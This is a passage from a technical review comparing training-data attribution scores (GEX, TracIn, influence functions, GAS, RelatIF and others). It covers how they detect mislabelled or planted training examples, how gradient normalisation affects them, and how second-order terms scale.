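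This happens because the loss has flat directions. In a direction with curvature h, the random shift has a standard deviation of 1/√(h + λ), so shifts are typically longest where the curvature is lowest. With λ = 0.01, the shift in a completely flat direction is typically about 10. If a network fits its data perfectly under squared error, the gradients of its outputs on the training examples have no component in these flat directions, so the straight-line approximation shows no change along them, but the actual loss changes after such a long move. Large networks have many such directions because, at a perfect fit to n examples with K outputs each, at most nK directions have any curvature.

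GEX gets its shifted parameters from further training instead. Starting from the final model, one continues stochastic gradient descent on the same training set for some hundreds of steps and saves the result, then repeats this to get M models θ₁ to θ_M. Next, one runs each example through the final model and all the saved ones, and records how far its loss has moved each time. The score is the average product of these movements:

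GEX(z, z′) = (1/M) Σₘ [L(z, θₘ) − L(z, θ̂)] · [L(z′, θₘ) − L(z′, θ̂)]

For self-influence, this is the average squared change in an example's own loss. Kim and colleagues used 32 models and 800 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.05. The original training ended with a learning rate near zero, so restarting at 0.05 disturbs the network. They expect this to change the losses of influential examples considerably but those of typical examples only a little.

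The method needs no checkpoints from the original training, so it also works for models published without them, provided that the training data are available. Scoring takes only forward passes, but the extra training takes more compute. On CIFAR-10, 800 steps with batches of 1,024 images are about 16 passes through the data. If each of the 32 models takes that many, the total is over 500 passes, compared with 200 for the original training. Using only four models avoids much of this extra training and still gives an average precision of 0.963, compared with 0.983 for all 32.

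### Finite changes in the loss

A linear approximation can underestimate changes in the logistic loss. An example with a margin of 5 has a loss of 0.007 and a slope of −0.0067. If further training lowers its margin by 3, the slope predicts a rise in loss of 0.020. The actual rise is 0.120, six times as large, because the curve gets steeper as the margin falls. GEX squares the change in loss for self-influence, so the factor of six becomes about 36.

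Finite changes give larger numbers, which alone would not improve a ranking, but they can also reverse the order of two examples. Suppose the network fits a slightly unusual clean image with a margin of 3 and a mislabelled image with a margin of 5. Further training lowers the first margin by 1 and the second by 6, because the other images support only the clean label.

| Image | Margin before | Margin after | Rise predicted by the slope | Actual rise |
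|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.078 |
| Mislabelled | 5 | −1 | 0.040 | 1.307 |

The clean image ranks first under the straight-line estimate because its loss was initially steeper, but the mislabelled image is far ahead when ranked by the actual losses. A network that confidently fits wrong labels can produce many such pairs.

### Detecting wrong labels

Kim and colleagues gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 random labels, trained a ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) and ranked the images by self-influence. They repeated this on ImageNet (about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes) with a vision transformer. The table gives AUC and average precision multiplied by 100, so a perfect ranking scores 100 on both.

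| Score | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 average precision | ImageNet AUC | ImageNet average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEX | 99.74 | 98.31 | 99.39 | 95.22 |
| EL2N | 98.29 | 95.82 | 87.28 | 38.37 |
| Projected TracIn | 89.56 | 44.26 | 72.22 | 15.09 |
| GEX with linearised losses | 64.11 | 18.34 | – | – |
| Random projections, final model | 62.70 | 17.90 | 76.09 | 12.08 |
| Arnoldi | 61.64 | 17.05 | 73.95 | 16.09 |

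Projected TracIn sums over five checkpoints from the second half of training and reduces each gradient to 20 random projections. Full TracIn scored about the same on CIFAR-10, so the reduction does little harm. The next-to-last row gives results for the same reduction applied to gradients from the final model alone. Arnoldi is an influence function that keeps only the 20 directions of highest curvature.

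GEX scored highest on both datasets, well above the gradient-based scores. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 means that, on average, only about 120 of the 45,000 clean images rank above a mislabelled one. It also did well on labels from human annotators, whose mistakes are less random. On the most error-prone version of these labels for CIFAR-10, GEX scored 96.20 and 94.89, while projected TracIn scored 77.24 and 65.17.

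The row with linearised losses is the most direct evidence that finite changes matter. It uses the same saved models as GEX, but replaces each change in loss with the product of the final model's gradient and the parameter shift. This lowers the average precision from 98.31 to 18.34, which shows that the final model's gradients do not predict how the losses change during the further training.

This does not show that every product of gradients would fail. Arnoldi, for instance, has a separate weakness because it keeps the directions of highest curvature, to which the inverse Hessian gives the least weight. On the two circles, restricting the influence function to the top 50 directions lowered its AUC from 99.50 to 72.33, although both versions were products of gradients.

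### Mixtures and single peaks

Proposition 3.1 assumes that the gradients of clean and mislabelled examples come from the same stable distribution. They more plausibly come from a mixture of distributions, which can give two peaks even when the score is quadratic. Suppose each gradient has 100 independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 for clean examples and 3 for mislabelled ones. The squared length is then about 100, give or take 14, for clean gradients and about 900, give or take 127, for mislabelled ones, so the two groups hardly ever overlap.

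The random projections that Kim and colleagues plotted cannot rule out such a mixture, because both groups are centred on zero along any single direction and together form one symmetric peak.

The proposition also requires the gradients to centre on zero, but doesn't state this condition. If a model has one parameter and its gradients are Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the density of the squared gradients has one peak at zero and another near 7. For heavy-tailed distributions, the proof treats a sum of squared stable variables as stable itself, which in general is true only in the limit of many independent terms. A more careful proof may reach the same conclusion, but it would still assume a single distribution.

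Even when the scores have a single peak, the ranking can be good. If the mislabelled examples make up the top tenth of a single-peaked distribution, the AUC is perfect. Taking the logarithm of every score can also change the number of peaks without changing the ranking. On the MNIST digits, where projected TracIn gave a single peak, Kim and colleagues report an AUC of 97.19 and an average precision of 70.56. These scores were still useful, though GEX did better, at 99.99 and 99.91.

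### Finding a threshold

The shape of the distribution matters more when nobody knows how many labels are wrong and a program has to choose the cut-off. Kim and colleagues tested this with Otsu's method, which splits numbers into two groups to minimize the variation within them. They relabelled every image above the cut-off, ruling out its given label and spreading the weight over the other classes according to the network's predictions, and then retrained the network.

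On CIFAR-10, the network reached a test accuracy of 90.94% when 10% of the labels were wrong and 95.75% when all were correct. Relabelling with GEX raised accuracy to 93.54%, recovering a little over half of the lost accuracy. Relabelling with projected TracIn (90.82%) or Arnoldi (91.10%) made almost no difference. This supports the view that clustered scores are a practical problem for automatic thresholds.

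EL2N ranked the images almost as well as GEX, yet relabelling with it lowered the accuracy to 89.40%. Otsu's method presumably set the threshold too low, so the relabelling changed many correct labels. Someone who knew roughly what share of the labels was wrong could cut the ranking at that point instead of relying on the shape of the histogram.

### The timing of the measurement

EL2N also poses a problem for the claim that the product form is at fault. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proposed the score to find training examples that can be left out. It is the expected length of the error vector p − y, computed a few epochs into training and averaged over several runs.

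"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" derives EL2N from the length of the gradient. Leaving an example out of a training step changes the loss of any other example by at most a constant times the length of the omitted example's gradient. That gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where the rows of J are the sensitivities of the logits to the weights. If these rows are roughly perpendicular and similar in length, the gradient's length is roughly proportional to the length of the error p − y, which EL2N measures. The paper found that this approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs.

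Under the plain product, an example's self-influence is the square of its gradient's length, so ranking examples by either gives the same order. EL2N approximates that ranking early in training. Kim and colleagues computed EL2N from the first 20 of 200 epochs and averaged five runs. Its average precision of 95.82 on CIFAR-10 suggests that the product form does little damage if one measures the errors before the network has learned the wrong labels.

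GEX makes a similar measurement in a different way. Once the network has fitted an example, the example's loss is close to zero, so the change in loss that GEX records is roughly the example's loss in the perturbed model. The example's self-influence is therefore close to the average of its squared loss across models that have partly lost their fit to the wrong labels.

Kim and colleagues also computed projected TracIn at the models GEX had saved instead of at the final model. The score was still a product of gradients, so the experiment helps separate the effect of multiplying gradients from the effect of the choice of model. On MNIST, the average precision rose from 20.61, for random projections at the final model, to 97.00, close to the 99.87 for GEX. On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 62.70 to 90.96, but the average precision reached only 41.52. The choice of model accounts for most of the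 gap on MNIST and part of it on CIFAR-10. Differences in sensitivity between images may explain some of the rest, since EL2N leaves sensitivity out and does much better.

The gradient-based scores also did well on DBpedia, a set of short encyclopedia texts in which 10% of the examples again had wrong labels. Random projections, projected TracIn and Arnoldi all had an AUC above 98 and an average precision of about 80, compared with 97.83 for GEX. Kim and colleagues chose the training settings to reach about 95.5% accuracy on the training set. The network therefore probably had not fitted all of the wrong labels, and those it had not fitted still produced large gradients that helped identify them.

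On ImageNet, EL2N fell well behind GEX, with an average precision of 38.37, possibly because of a poor choice of epoch. The vision transformer trained with batches of 4,096 images, and its learning rate rose for the first 10,000 steps. Twenty epochs are about 6,300 steps, so if EL2N used the same 20 epochs there, its scores came from a network whose learning rate was still rising.

### Later tests of GEX

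*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GEX on CIFAR images with labels from human annotators. On the most error-prone labels for CIFAR-10, GEX had an AUC of 93.28 and an average precision of 94.16, close to the original results. TracIn had 65.74 and 62.91. The paper's own method did slightly better than GEX, at 96.46 and 94.97, but it also tunes the network on a clean validation set. On CIFAR-100, GEX had the best average precision of all the methods, 89.05. That fell to 84.26 with one further training run instead of 32.

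Their experiments also support the explanation based on timing. On CIFAR-10, they tracked TracIn and an influence function during training and found that both detected wrong labels best when validation accuracy was high, and became ineffective once the network had converged on the noisy labels. Choosing the best checkpoint for DataInf, an influence function that uses a fast approximation of the inverse Hessian, raised its AUC from 55.49 to 81.36. They chose that checkpoint using these same results, so a practitioner could not count on the full gain. On CIFAR-100, using the best checkpoint did not improve DataInf's AUC.

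GEX did less well when Ye and colleagues used influence scores to choose the correct label. For each image, they tried every possible label and kept the one with the most helpful influence on the validation set, a comparison that isn't needed to detect a wrong label. GEX picked the correct label for 80.35% of images with the most error-prone CIFAR-10 labels, but only 22.41% on CIFAR-100, where their own method reached 70.61%.

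Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*. They corrupted 20% of the labels and counted how many of the corrupted labels each method ranked in its top 20%. A random ranking would place about a fifth of them there.

| Dataset | GEX | TracIn | Influence function | Diff-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.0% | 79.5% | 42.2% | 91.4% |
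| Tiny-ImageNet | 72.7% | 76.3% | 21.1% | 88.2% |
| ImageNet | 23.1% | 46.4% | 19.1% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K | 77.2% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 86.1% |

Diff-In, their own method, adds second-order terms along the training path. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after changing some of the answers.

GEX and TracIn perform about equally well on three of the four datasets, mainly because TracIn does much better than it did for Kim and colleagues. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, projected TracIn had an average precision of 21.62 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 43.79 when 30% were. They took its checkpoints only from the second half of training, when the network may already have learned many wrong labels. Tan and colleagues describe sampling checkpoints evenly throughout training for Diff-In, and may have done the same for TracIn.

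On ImageNet, GEX was nearly perfect in the original paper but little better than chance in the test by Tan and colleagues, who used a ResNet-50 instead of a vision transformer and a different share of wrong labels. In their test, ranking examples by loss found 19.5% of the wrong labels, no better than chance, so the network had probably fitted wrong labels about as well as correct ones. If so, the further training in GEX may have been too mild to undo the fit. Testing several learning rates for that training would show whether it was.

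*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) supports using measured losses. It tests a different method, Forward-INF, which scores examples with forward passes. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20% of which had random labels, Forward-INF detected the label errors better than influence functions did. The sample was small because influence functions took so much computation.

All these tests concern label errors. Kim and colleagues compared GEX with leave-one-out retraining only on the two circles and give no bound on its error. There is also reason to doubt its scores between different examples. The average product of two loss changes equals their covariance plus the product of their averages. If the network has fitted two unrelated images, any appreciable change in their losses from further training must be an increase. Both averages are therefore positive, and GEX gives the pair a positive score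 even when the losses do not move together.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the covariance instead, which removes this second part. They sample parameters near the trained network by adding random noise and a pull back towards θ̂ to gradient descent, and measure how the losses of two examples vary together across these samples. When the Hessian is invertible, the ordinary influence function is the leading term of their score, which also includes the effects of finite changes.

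Kreer and colleagues tested their score by retraining a small network on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and computing the LDS. The score matched EK-FAC, an influence function that approximates the curvature layer by layer, and did slightly better on smaller datasets. EK-FAC is a product of gradients, so multiplying gradients did not greatly hurt its predictions of the retraining results. It was also about five times faster in these experiments. When they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters, their score did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models.

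## The view that gradient size should be removed from the score

Another proposal keeps the product of two gradients but removes their lengths, so the score depends mainly on their directions. Proponents argue that a short gradient usually reflects a small loss, and that an example with a small loss can still matter a lot. The evidence for this is good when many similar examples act together, but weaker when a single example is deleted.

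### The low-loss penalty

In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) looked for training examples that an attacker had planted to make a model misclassify a particular input. The planted examples must have a large influence on that input for the attack to work, but standard influence scores often ranked them low. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute this to the low-loss penalty, which arises because the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output tends to be small when the loss is small.

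For models with a single output, they prove that an example with a lower loss than another always has a slope that is smaller in size. The proof assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, and that it either always falls as the output rises or is symmetric about zero. A convex loss that always falls, such as the logistic loss, gets flatter as it falls, so a lower loss means a gentler slope. With a symmetric loss, such as squared error as a function of the prediction error, both the loss and the size of the slope grow with the distance from zero.

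With more than two classes, an example with a higher loss can have a shorter error vector, p − y. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.50 and a single wrong class the other 0.50. The error vector has length 0.71. If the network instead gives the correct class 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over the nine wrong classes, the loss is higher but the length is only 0.58. The theorem also doesn't account for how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's main experiment, however, gradient lengths followed the losses closely.

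### Handwritten zeros among frogs and airplanes

In that experiment, they trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images of the two classes. They then added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, labeled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified test digits almost at random, with an error rate of 47.5%, while networks trained with them classified every test zero as an airplane. The 150 zeros therefore determine the prediction, and a good influence score for a test zero should rank them at the top.

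Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 ResNet9 networks from different random starts. For each network, they scored the training examples by their influence on one randomly chosen handwritten zero from the test set. They evaluated the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision and would be about 0.015 for a random ranking. No standard score consistently placed the handwritten zeros in the training set among the five most influential examples, and influence functions placed images of frogs there.

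The median loss of the zeros was often several orders of magnitude below that of many frogs and airplanes, both during training and at the end. TracIn did best among the standard scores when it used saved checkpoints, probably because some were saved while the zeros still had the higher loss. Scores based only on the final model did worse by up to a factor of ten. Rescaling each gradient to length one, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call renormalisation, raised the area by up to 25 times. The top five examples were then consistently zeros.

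The original scores may have been right, since the zeros are near-copies of one another and each leave-one-out effect is probably tiny. But removing the whole group can have a much larger effect, as a logistic model with one parameter shows. Suppose the model is trained on 150 identical examples with the label 1, with a small penalty on the parameter so that training stops at a margin of 8. The loss on a similar test example is then 0.0003. The influence function predicts that deleting one training example raises this loss by 0.000002, which is almost exactly right. The 150 predictions add up to 0.0003, but deleting all 150 examples lets the penalty pull the parameter to zero, and the test loss rises to 0.69, an increase over 2,000 times the predicted total.

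The score can be accurate for each example in a group but badly wrong about their combined effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey of influence methods that a group's effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' individual effects. Renormalisation does not estimate this larger effect, but it lets members of such a group rank highly.

### Renormalised influence functions and GAS

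The renormalised influence function changes only the training gradient:

(1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹ (g / ‖g‖)

The test gradient has the same length for every training example, so dividing by that length would not change the ranking. This score discards the length of g but keeps information about curvature, because a unit vector in a flat direction still produces a large parameter shift.

Renormalising the checkpoint version of TracIn gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. Leaving out the constant batch size, the formula is

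GAS(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ (gᵢ·g′ᵢ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g′ᵢ‖), for checkpoints i = 1, …, k

Each term in the GAS sum is the learning rate multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the training and test gradients at one checkpoint. The cosine ignores the length of both gradients. The test gradient's length matters here because it changes between checkpoints, and dividing by it stops a few checkpoints with large test gradients from dominating the sum. GAS does not correct for curvature.

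GAS had the highest area in the experiment with the zeros. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested it on four published attacks. One added 50 sentences to the 67,349 used to train a film review classifier, and another added a burst of noise to recordings of spoken digits. In both cases GAS identified the planted examples almost perfectly. Some clean recordings had longer gradients than any planted one, so ranking by gradient length alone would have failed.

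### How normalisation can reverse a ranking

Suppose the test gradient is (1, 0). The network fits training example A badly, and A's gradient is (3, 4), with a length of 5. The network fits training example B well, and B's gradient is (0.02, 0).

| Score | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the gradients | 3 | 0.02 |
| Product divided by the length of the training gradient | 0.6 | 1 |
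| Product divided by the squared length of the training gradient | 0.12 | 50 |

The plain product ranks A far ahead of B, while dividing by the gradient's length puts B first. If the loss is quadratic with an identity Hessian, deleting A changes the test loss about 150 times as much as deleting B, to first order, so the normalised ranking is wrong for single deletions. But if the training set contains 200 copies of B, their products add up to 4, which is more than A's 3. The normalised score would then be better for finding that group.

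Dividing by the squared length instead measures the effect of a parameter change just large enough to lower the loss on a training example by a fixed amount ε, which Bacha and George (2025) consider in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. To first order, the change is −εg/‖g‖², and it lowers the test loss by ε g·g′/‖g‖². An example that the network already fits well needs a very large change, which explains B's score of 50. This version therefore favours examples with small gradients, whereas the plain product penalises them.

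Bacha and George use the cosine in their own method, which traces a prediction to regions of particular training images. They chose it partly because Hanawa and colleagues had found that it best met three basic requirements for explanations based on similar examples. Two of these concern whether the top-ranked examples share the test example's class or subclass. These requirements are sensible for an explanation, but meeting them does not show what would happen after retraining.

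### Removing ordinary images and retraining

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested whether renormalisation helps without an attack. For each of five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they trained a ResNet9 on the other eight classes and then fine-tuned it on the pair. In each of 30 trials per pair, they chose a test image that 10–20% of fine-tuned networks misclassified, so that removing even a small share of the training data would have a measurable effect. They then removed the top-ranked training images, fine-tuned 20 new networks on the rest and counted how many misclassified the test image.

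Renormalised scores did at least as well as the originals at every share of images removed. The advantage of renormalised influence functions shrank as more images were removed, and their results levelled off at about 10%. GAS kept improving and stayed ahead of TracIn. The original influence functions and TracIn also did much better than random removal, so they had found influential images. The test supports renormalisation for finding influential groups in ordinary data, although it covers only two-class problems and borderline test images.

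### RelatIF

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) raised a different objection, that influence functions often returned the same few outliers or mislabelled images as explanations for many different predictions. These examples have large effects on the whole model, so they affect its predictions on almost any test input. Barshan and colleagues wanted to find examples that matter specifically for one prediction.

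They therefore ask how much one could change the test loss by reweighting a training example if the parameters may move by at most a distance δ. Changing the example's weight by ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹g, so ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹g‖. To first order, the test loss changes by ε g′ᵀH⁻¹g in size. Putting in the largest allowed ε and dropping the constant δ gives the score:

g′ᵀH⁻¹g / ‖H⁻¹g‖

One version of the score ranks training examples by the cosine between the test example's gradient and the parameter shift that each training example causes. A second version limits the expected change in the loss over the model's own predictions, and divides the influence score by √(gᵀH⁻¹g), the square root of self-influence without the factor 1/n.

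RelatIF removes more information about size than a renormalised influence function does. For example, two gradients of length one, in directions with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, cause parameter shifts with lengths in the ratio 1 to 100. RelatIF removes this difference by dividing by the length of the shift, whereas renormalised influence functions keep it because they divide by the length of the gradient.

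On a logistic regression for handwritten digits, Barshan and colleagues found the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Influence functions returned only 2,704 different images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.17. The first version of RelatIF returned 8,582 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. Barshan and colleagues also trained a model to classify surnames by language. For the Russian surname Vasyukov, influence functions returned Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi. RelatIF returned names with similar spelling, such as Gasyukov and Tsayukov.

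RelatIF's explanations are more specific, but the training examples it selects do not have larger leave-one-out effects. For 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues deleted the top-ranked training image and retrained with the same random seed.

| Method | Change in test loss | Change in losses across the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, limiting the parameter change | 0.0084 | 0.080 |
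| RelatIF, limiting the expected loss change | 0.0086 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

The training examples RelatIF selected had about 80% of the effect on the test image and less than a tenth of the effect on the training set. The gap in test loss is within the standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003, so the experiment does not establish which method finds larger effects or support the idea that removing gradient size improves the search for them.

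### Gradient size in different layers

Gradient lengths also differ between the layers of a network. In a ResNet9 that Hammoudeh and Lowd trained on poisoned images, the first convolutional layer and the final layer held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. Dividing the whole gradient by its length doesn't correct this imbalance, so these two layers still dominate the score.

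Layerwise renormalisation divides each layer's part of the gradient by its own length. At each checkpoint, GAS then becomes a sum of cosines, one per layer, so every layer counts equally however many parameters it has. This removes the relative sizes of the layers' gradients as well as the overall length. For renormalised influence functions, the layerwise version improved the detection of planted examples by up to 3.5 times. Layerwise GAS also did best in the removal test on ordinary images, though plain GAS was slightly better when Hammoudeh and Lowd removed a large share of the data.

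Weighting all layers equally may not be ideal, because some parts of a network produce large gradients that have little lasting effect. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) examines a small news classifier with 21,222 parameters outside its word embeddings. Only 102 of these were biases, the constants that a network adds to its intermediate results. Across the training examples and checkpoints, the total length of the bias gradients was slightly greater than that of the gradients for all the weights. Yet the biases moved only about a sixth as far as the weights during training, because the examples pushed them in opposing directions.

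Yeh and colleagues tested TracIn with and without the biases by deleting the most helpful examples and retraining. This lowered the output for the correct class by an average of 0.036 when the scores included the biases and 0.065 when they didn't, so the scores without biases had identified more influential examples. Gradient size was misleading here for a reason unrelated to low loss.

Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn how much weight each part of the network should get. They divide the parameters into groups, such as layers, and add up the product of the two gradients in each group with a weight wⱼ:

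score = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ·g′ⱼ

The weights are the same for every training example, so they change only the balance between groups, and differences in gradient length between examples stay in the score.

To derive the best weights wⱼ, Li and colleagues treat each group's product as the true influence multiplied by a sensitivity αⱼ, plus independent noise with variance σⱼ². The total's signal-to-noise ratio is highest when wⱼ is proportional to αⱼ/σⱼ². Because αⱼ and σⱼ² are unknown, the method starts with the rankings of an existing score and treats the top k examples as truly influential. It then adjusts the weights to maximize the average score of the top k relative to the norm of the vector of all scores, updating the top k as it goes.

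The learned weights raised the LDS of TracIn at the final model from 0.11 to 0.24 on a ResNet-18 trained on 50,000 ImageNet images, and from 0.06 to 0.09 on a small GPT-2 language model. But a poor choice of k can lower the LDS. On a set of 600 generated images, using the top 100 examples reduced it from 0.093 to 0.062. The gains suggest that plain products perform poorly partly because of the balance between layers, and that correcting this balance doesn't require discarding the size of each example's gradient.

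### Cosine scores for choosing fine-tuning data

Many methods for choosing fine-tuning data use gradient cosines. *LESS* (2024) selects instruction-following examples likely to help a language model with a particular task. It found that longer answers have shorter gradients, because an example's gradient is the average of the gradients for its answer's tokens. If the token gradients were unrelated and similar in size, an answer 100 times as long would have a gradient about a tenth as long. Plain products therefore favour short answers. In its experiments, training on data chosen with plain products worked markedly worse than training on data chosen with cosines, and sometimes worse than training on random data.

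This bias depends on whether token losses are averaged or summed. Heo and colleagues sum them, which would make the gradients of longer texts larger under the same assumption. The cosine is the same either way, because dividing a gradient by the number of tokens does not change its direction. This is a good reason to normalise when examples differ greatly in length, whether or not the low-loss penalty is a problem.

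*Influcoder* (2026) follows LESS in using cosines, so that examples with large gradients do not get too much weight. It trains a smaller model to reproduce the rankings, and computes gradients only for LoRA parameters, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. Sindlinger and colleagues use the cosine at the final checkpoint as the simplest of their three scores. Using the cosine removes all differences in gradient length, including those due to the loss.

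*Select or Project?* (2026) stores the dot products of gradients separately for each component of a language model. Adding these up over any chosen set of components and dividing by the combined gradient lengths gives the exact cosine for that set. Unlike in layerwise renormalisation, components with longer gradients still count for more.

*CompassPlay* (2026) directly compares a plain product with a cosine during training. One model proposes training problems for another and earns more reward when a problem's gradient agrees with a reference gradient. Two runs with the same random seed differed only in which of the two measures they used for this agreement. The plain product led for much of the run on problems outside the training domain, but the cosine overtook it around step 160. Over the last 50 of 200 steps, average accuracy with the cosine was 2.3 percentage points higher inside the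 training domain and 3.0 points higher outside it. With only one run of each, these differences could be due to chance.

### Storing gradients with one bit per number

Storing the gradients of a large model takes a lot of space, so researchers project them onto fewer coordinates and store each one with less precision. At the extreme, they keep only each coordinate's sign. *QLESS* (2025) does this for LESS, reducing the stored gradients from 16.54 GB to 1.03 GB. Models fine-tuned on the selected data scored only a few points lower on benchmarks than with 16-bit storage.

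All vectors of signs with the same number of coordinates have the same length, so one-bit storage cannot record the size of a gradient. LESS had already discarded that size by using cosines. One-bit storage also loses the relative sizes of the coordinates. If the coordinates follow a bell curve around zero, the vector of signs still has a cosine of about 0.80 with the original, so it keeps much of the direction.

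EOGP, the method of Heo and colleagues, stores the sign of each gradient coordinate and the average absolute size of the coordinates in each linear layer. To compute the score, it multiplies the signs by the test example's coordinates and then by this average. The score therefore still reflects differences in size between training examples and between layers, but not between coordinates in the same layer. At 96 KB per training example on GPT-2, EOGP had a higher LDS than any of the other compression methods had at 1,536 KB.

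Heo and colleagues also compared one-bit with 16-bit scores while keeping the number of coordinates fixed. The median correlation was between 0.89 and 0.92 for EOGP and between 0.09 and 0.60 for a competing method that uses random projections. They suggest that EOGP loses less because it first rescales gradients according to curvature, which may make the coordinates more even in size. EOGP keeps the overall size of each layer's gradient, so these results are not evidence that this size is unimportant.

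### When gradient size is useful

Hammoudeh and Lowd agree that examples with large gradients have large effects on a model, but they object that standard scores rely so heavily on gradient size that they miss influential examples with small gradients. For some tasks, gradient size is the main clue. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a family of methods based on the observation that mislabelled examples have unusually large gradients, which point against those of normal examples.

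Full normalisation makes self-influence useless for this task because the cosine between a gradient and itself is always 1, so every example gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5. In GAS, that score is the sum of the learning rates, as long as no gradient is exactly zero. Scores that include curvature are less affected. For example, the second version of RelatIF replaces self-influence with its square root, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

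One can still use cosines to look for wrong labels by comparing each training example with trusted examples. The mislabelled deer from the CIFAR-10 experiment would probably have a negative cosine with correctly labelled deer. Unlike self-influence, this method requires trusted examples.

Normalisation can also be the wrong choice when an example matters because the model is uncertain about it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) scores training examples by how much removing them increases the uncertainty about a test input. This score gives high-variance training examples more weight, whereas a cosine gives them less.

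Another problem is that very small gradients may have unreliable directions. Suppose that random variation, for example from data augmentation, adds an error of length 0.01 at right angles to each gradient. A gradient of length 1 turns by about half a degree, but one of length 0.001 turns by 84 degrees. The second gradient contributes little to a plain product, but after normalisation it counts as much as the first, although its direction is almost entirely noise. Random projection does not cause this problem, because its error shrinks in proportion to the gradient.

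Rounding has a similar effect. In a two-class classifier with a margin of 18, the wrong class has a probability of 0.000000015, and in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1. If the software subtracts the label from this rounded value, one entry of the error vector becomes zero while the other stays at 0.000000015. The computed error vector is then 45 degrees away from the true one, and dividing by its length does not correct the angle.

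If each example's loss includes the weight-decay penalty, all perfectly fitted examples have the same gradient, γθ̂, so they get the same score after normalisation, whatever they contain. Computing the gradients without the penalty avoids this.

Dividing by ‖g‖ + c instead of ‖g‖, where c is a small constant, would be a simple safeguard against noisy directions. Gradients much shorter than c would then get low scores, just as damping limits the contribution of flat directions in an influence function. But this would bring back part of the low-loss penalty, and it would help only if c were larger than the noise and smaller than the gradients of the examples we want to find.

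## The view that second-order terms are needed

A third proposal is to add curvature to the score. If the gradients of a trained network average to zero, the argument goes, the first-order term is small and the score must rely on the second-order term. This is correct for the average training loss, but not for the loss on a single test example, whose gradient is usually not zero.

### How the two terms scale

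Suppose that training without example z shifts the parameters by Δ. The loss on a test example then changes by approximately

g′·Δ + ½ ΔᵀH′Δ

where H′ is the Hessian of the loss on that test example. Putting in the influence function's estimate of the shift, Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹g, gives

(1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹g + (1/2n²) gᵀH⁻¹H′H⁻¹g

The first-order term is the ordinary influence function, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The second-order term shrinks in proportion to 1/n², so it is normally much smaller in a large dataset. A complete second-order formula would also correct the error of order 1/n² in the estimate of Δ.

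For the average training loss, the gradient at a stationary point is zero and the Hessian is H. The expression then reduces to

(1/2n²) gᵀH⁻¹g

This is the self-influence of z, without its factor of 1/n, divided by 2n². Ranking examples by their second-order effect on the training loss therefore gives the same order as ranking them by self-influence, which is already a first-order score.

When the model that estimates an average is fitted to 100 examples whose mean is 5, deleting the value 15 shifts θ̂ by about −0.1 and raises the average training loss by ½ × 0.1², or 0.005. For a test example with the value 7, the gradient is −2, so the first-order term is 0.2, which is 40 times the second-order term of 0.005. With 10,000 examples, the first-order term would be 4,000 times the second-order term.

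### When the first-order term vanishes

| Loss to predict | First-order term | Second-order term |
|---|---|---|
| Average training loss at a stationary point | 0 | gᵀH⁻¹g / 2n² |
| Test example with a non-zero gradient | g′ᵀH⁻¹g / n | gᵀH⁻¹H′H⁻¹g / 2n² |
| Test example with a zero gradient | 0 | gᵀH⁻¹H′H⁻¹g / 2n² |
| Any loss, if the deleted example has a zero gradient | 0 | 0 |

Both terms depend on the gradient g of the deleted example. Halving g halves the first-order term and divides the second-order term by four. Adding the second-order term therefore does not correct the small score of a training example that the network fits well, and on its own the term would reduce the scores of low-loss examples even more than the usual score does.

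The second-order term can matter when the network fits the test example almost exactly. For the squared-error loss ½r′², where r′ is the prediction error on the test example, a deletion that changes the prediction by δ changes the loss by exactly r′δ + ½δ². The second-order term is larger than the first-order term only if the prediction moves by more than twice its current error. Deleting one example among tens of thousands will seldom do that, unless the test example is the deleted example or a near-copy of it.

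With cross-entropy loss, the second-order term does not dominate even when the fit is very confident. In the logistic model, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin never exceeds the size of its slope, and both approach zero together as the margin grows. If a deletion shifts the margin by 0.01, the second-order term is at most 0.5% of the first-order term, however small both are.

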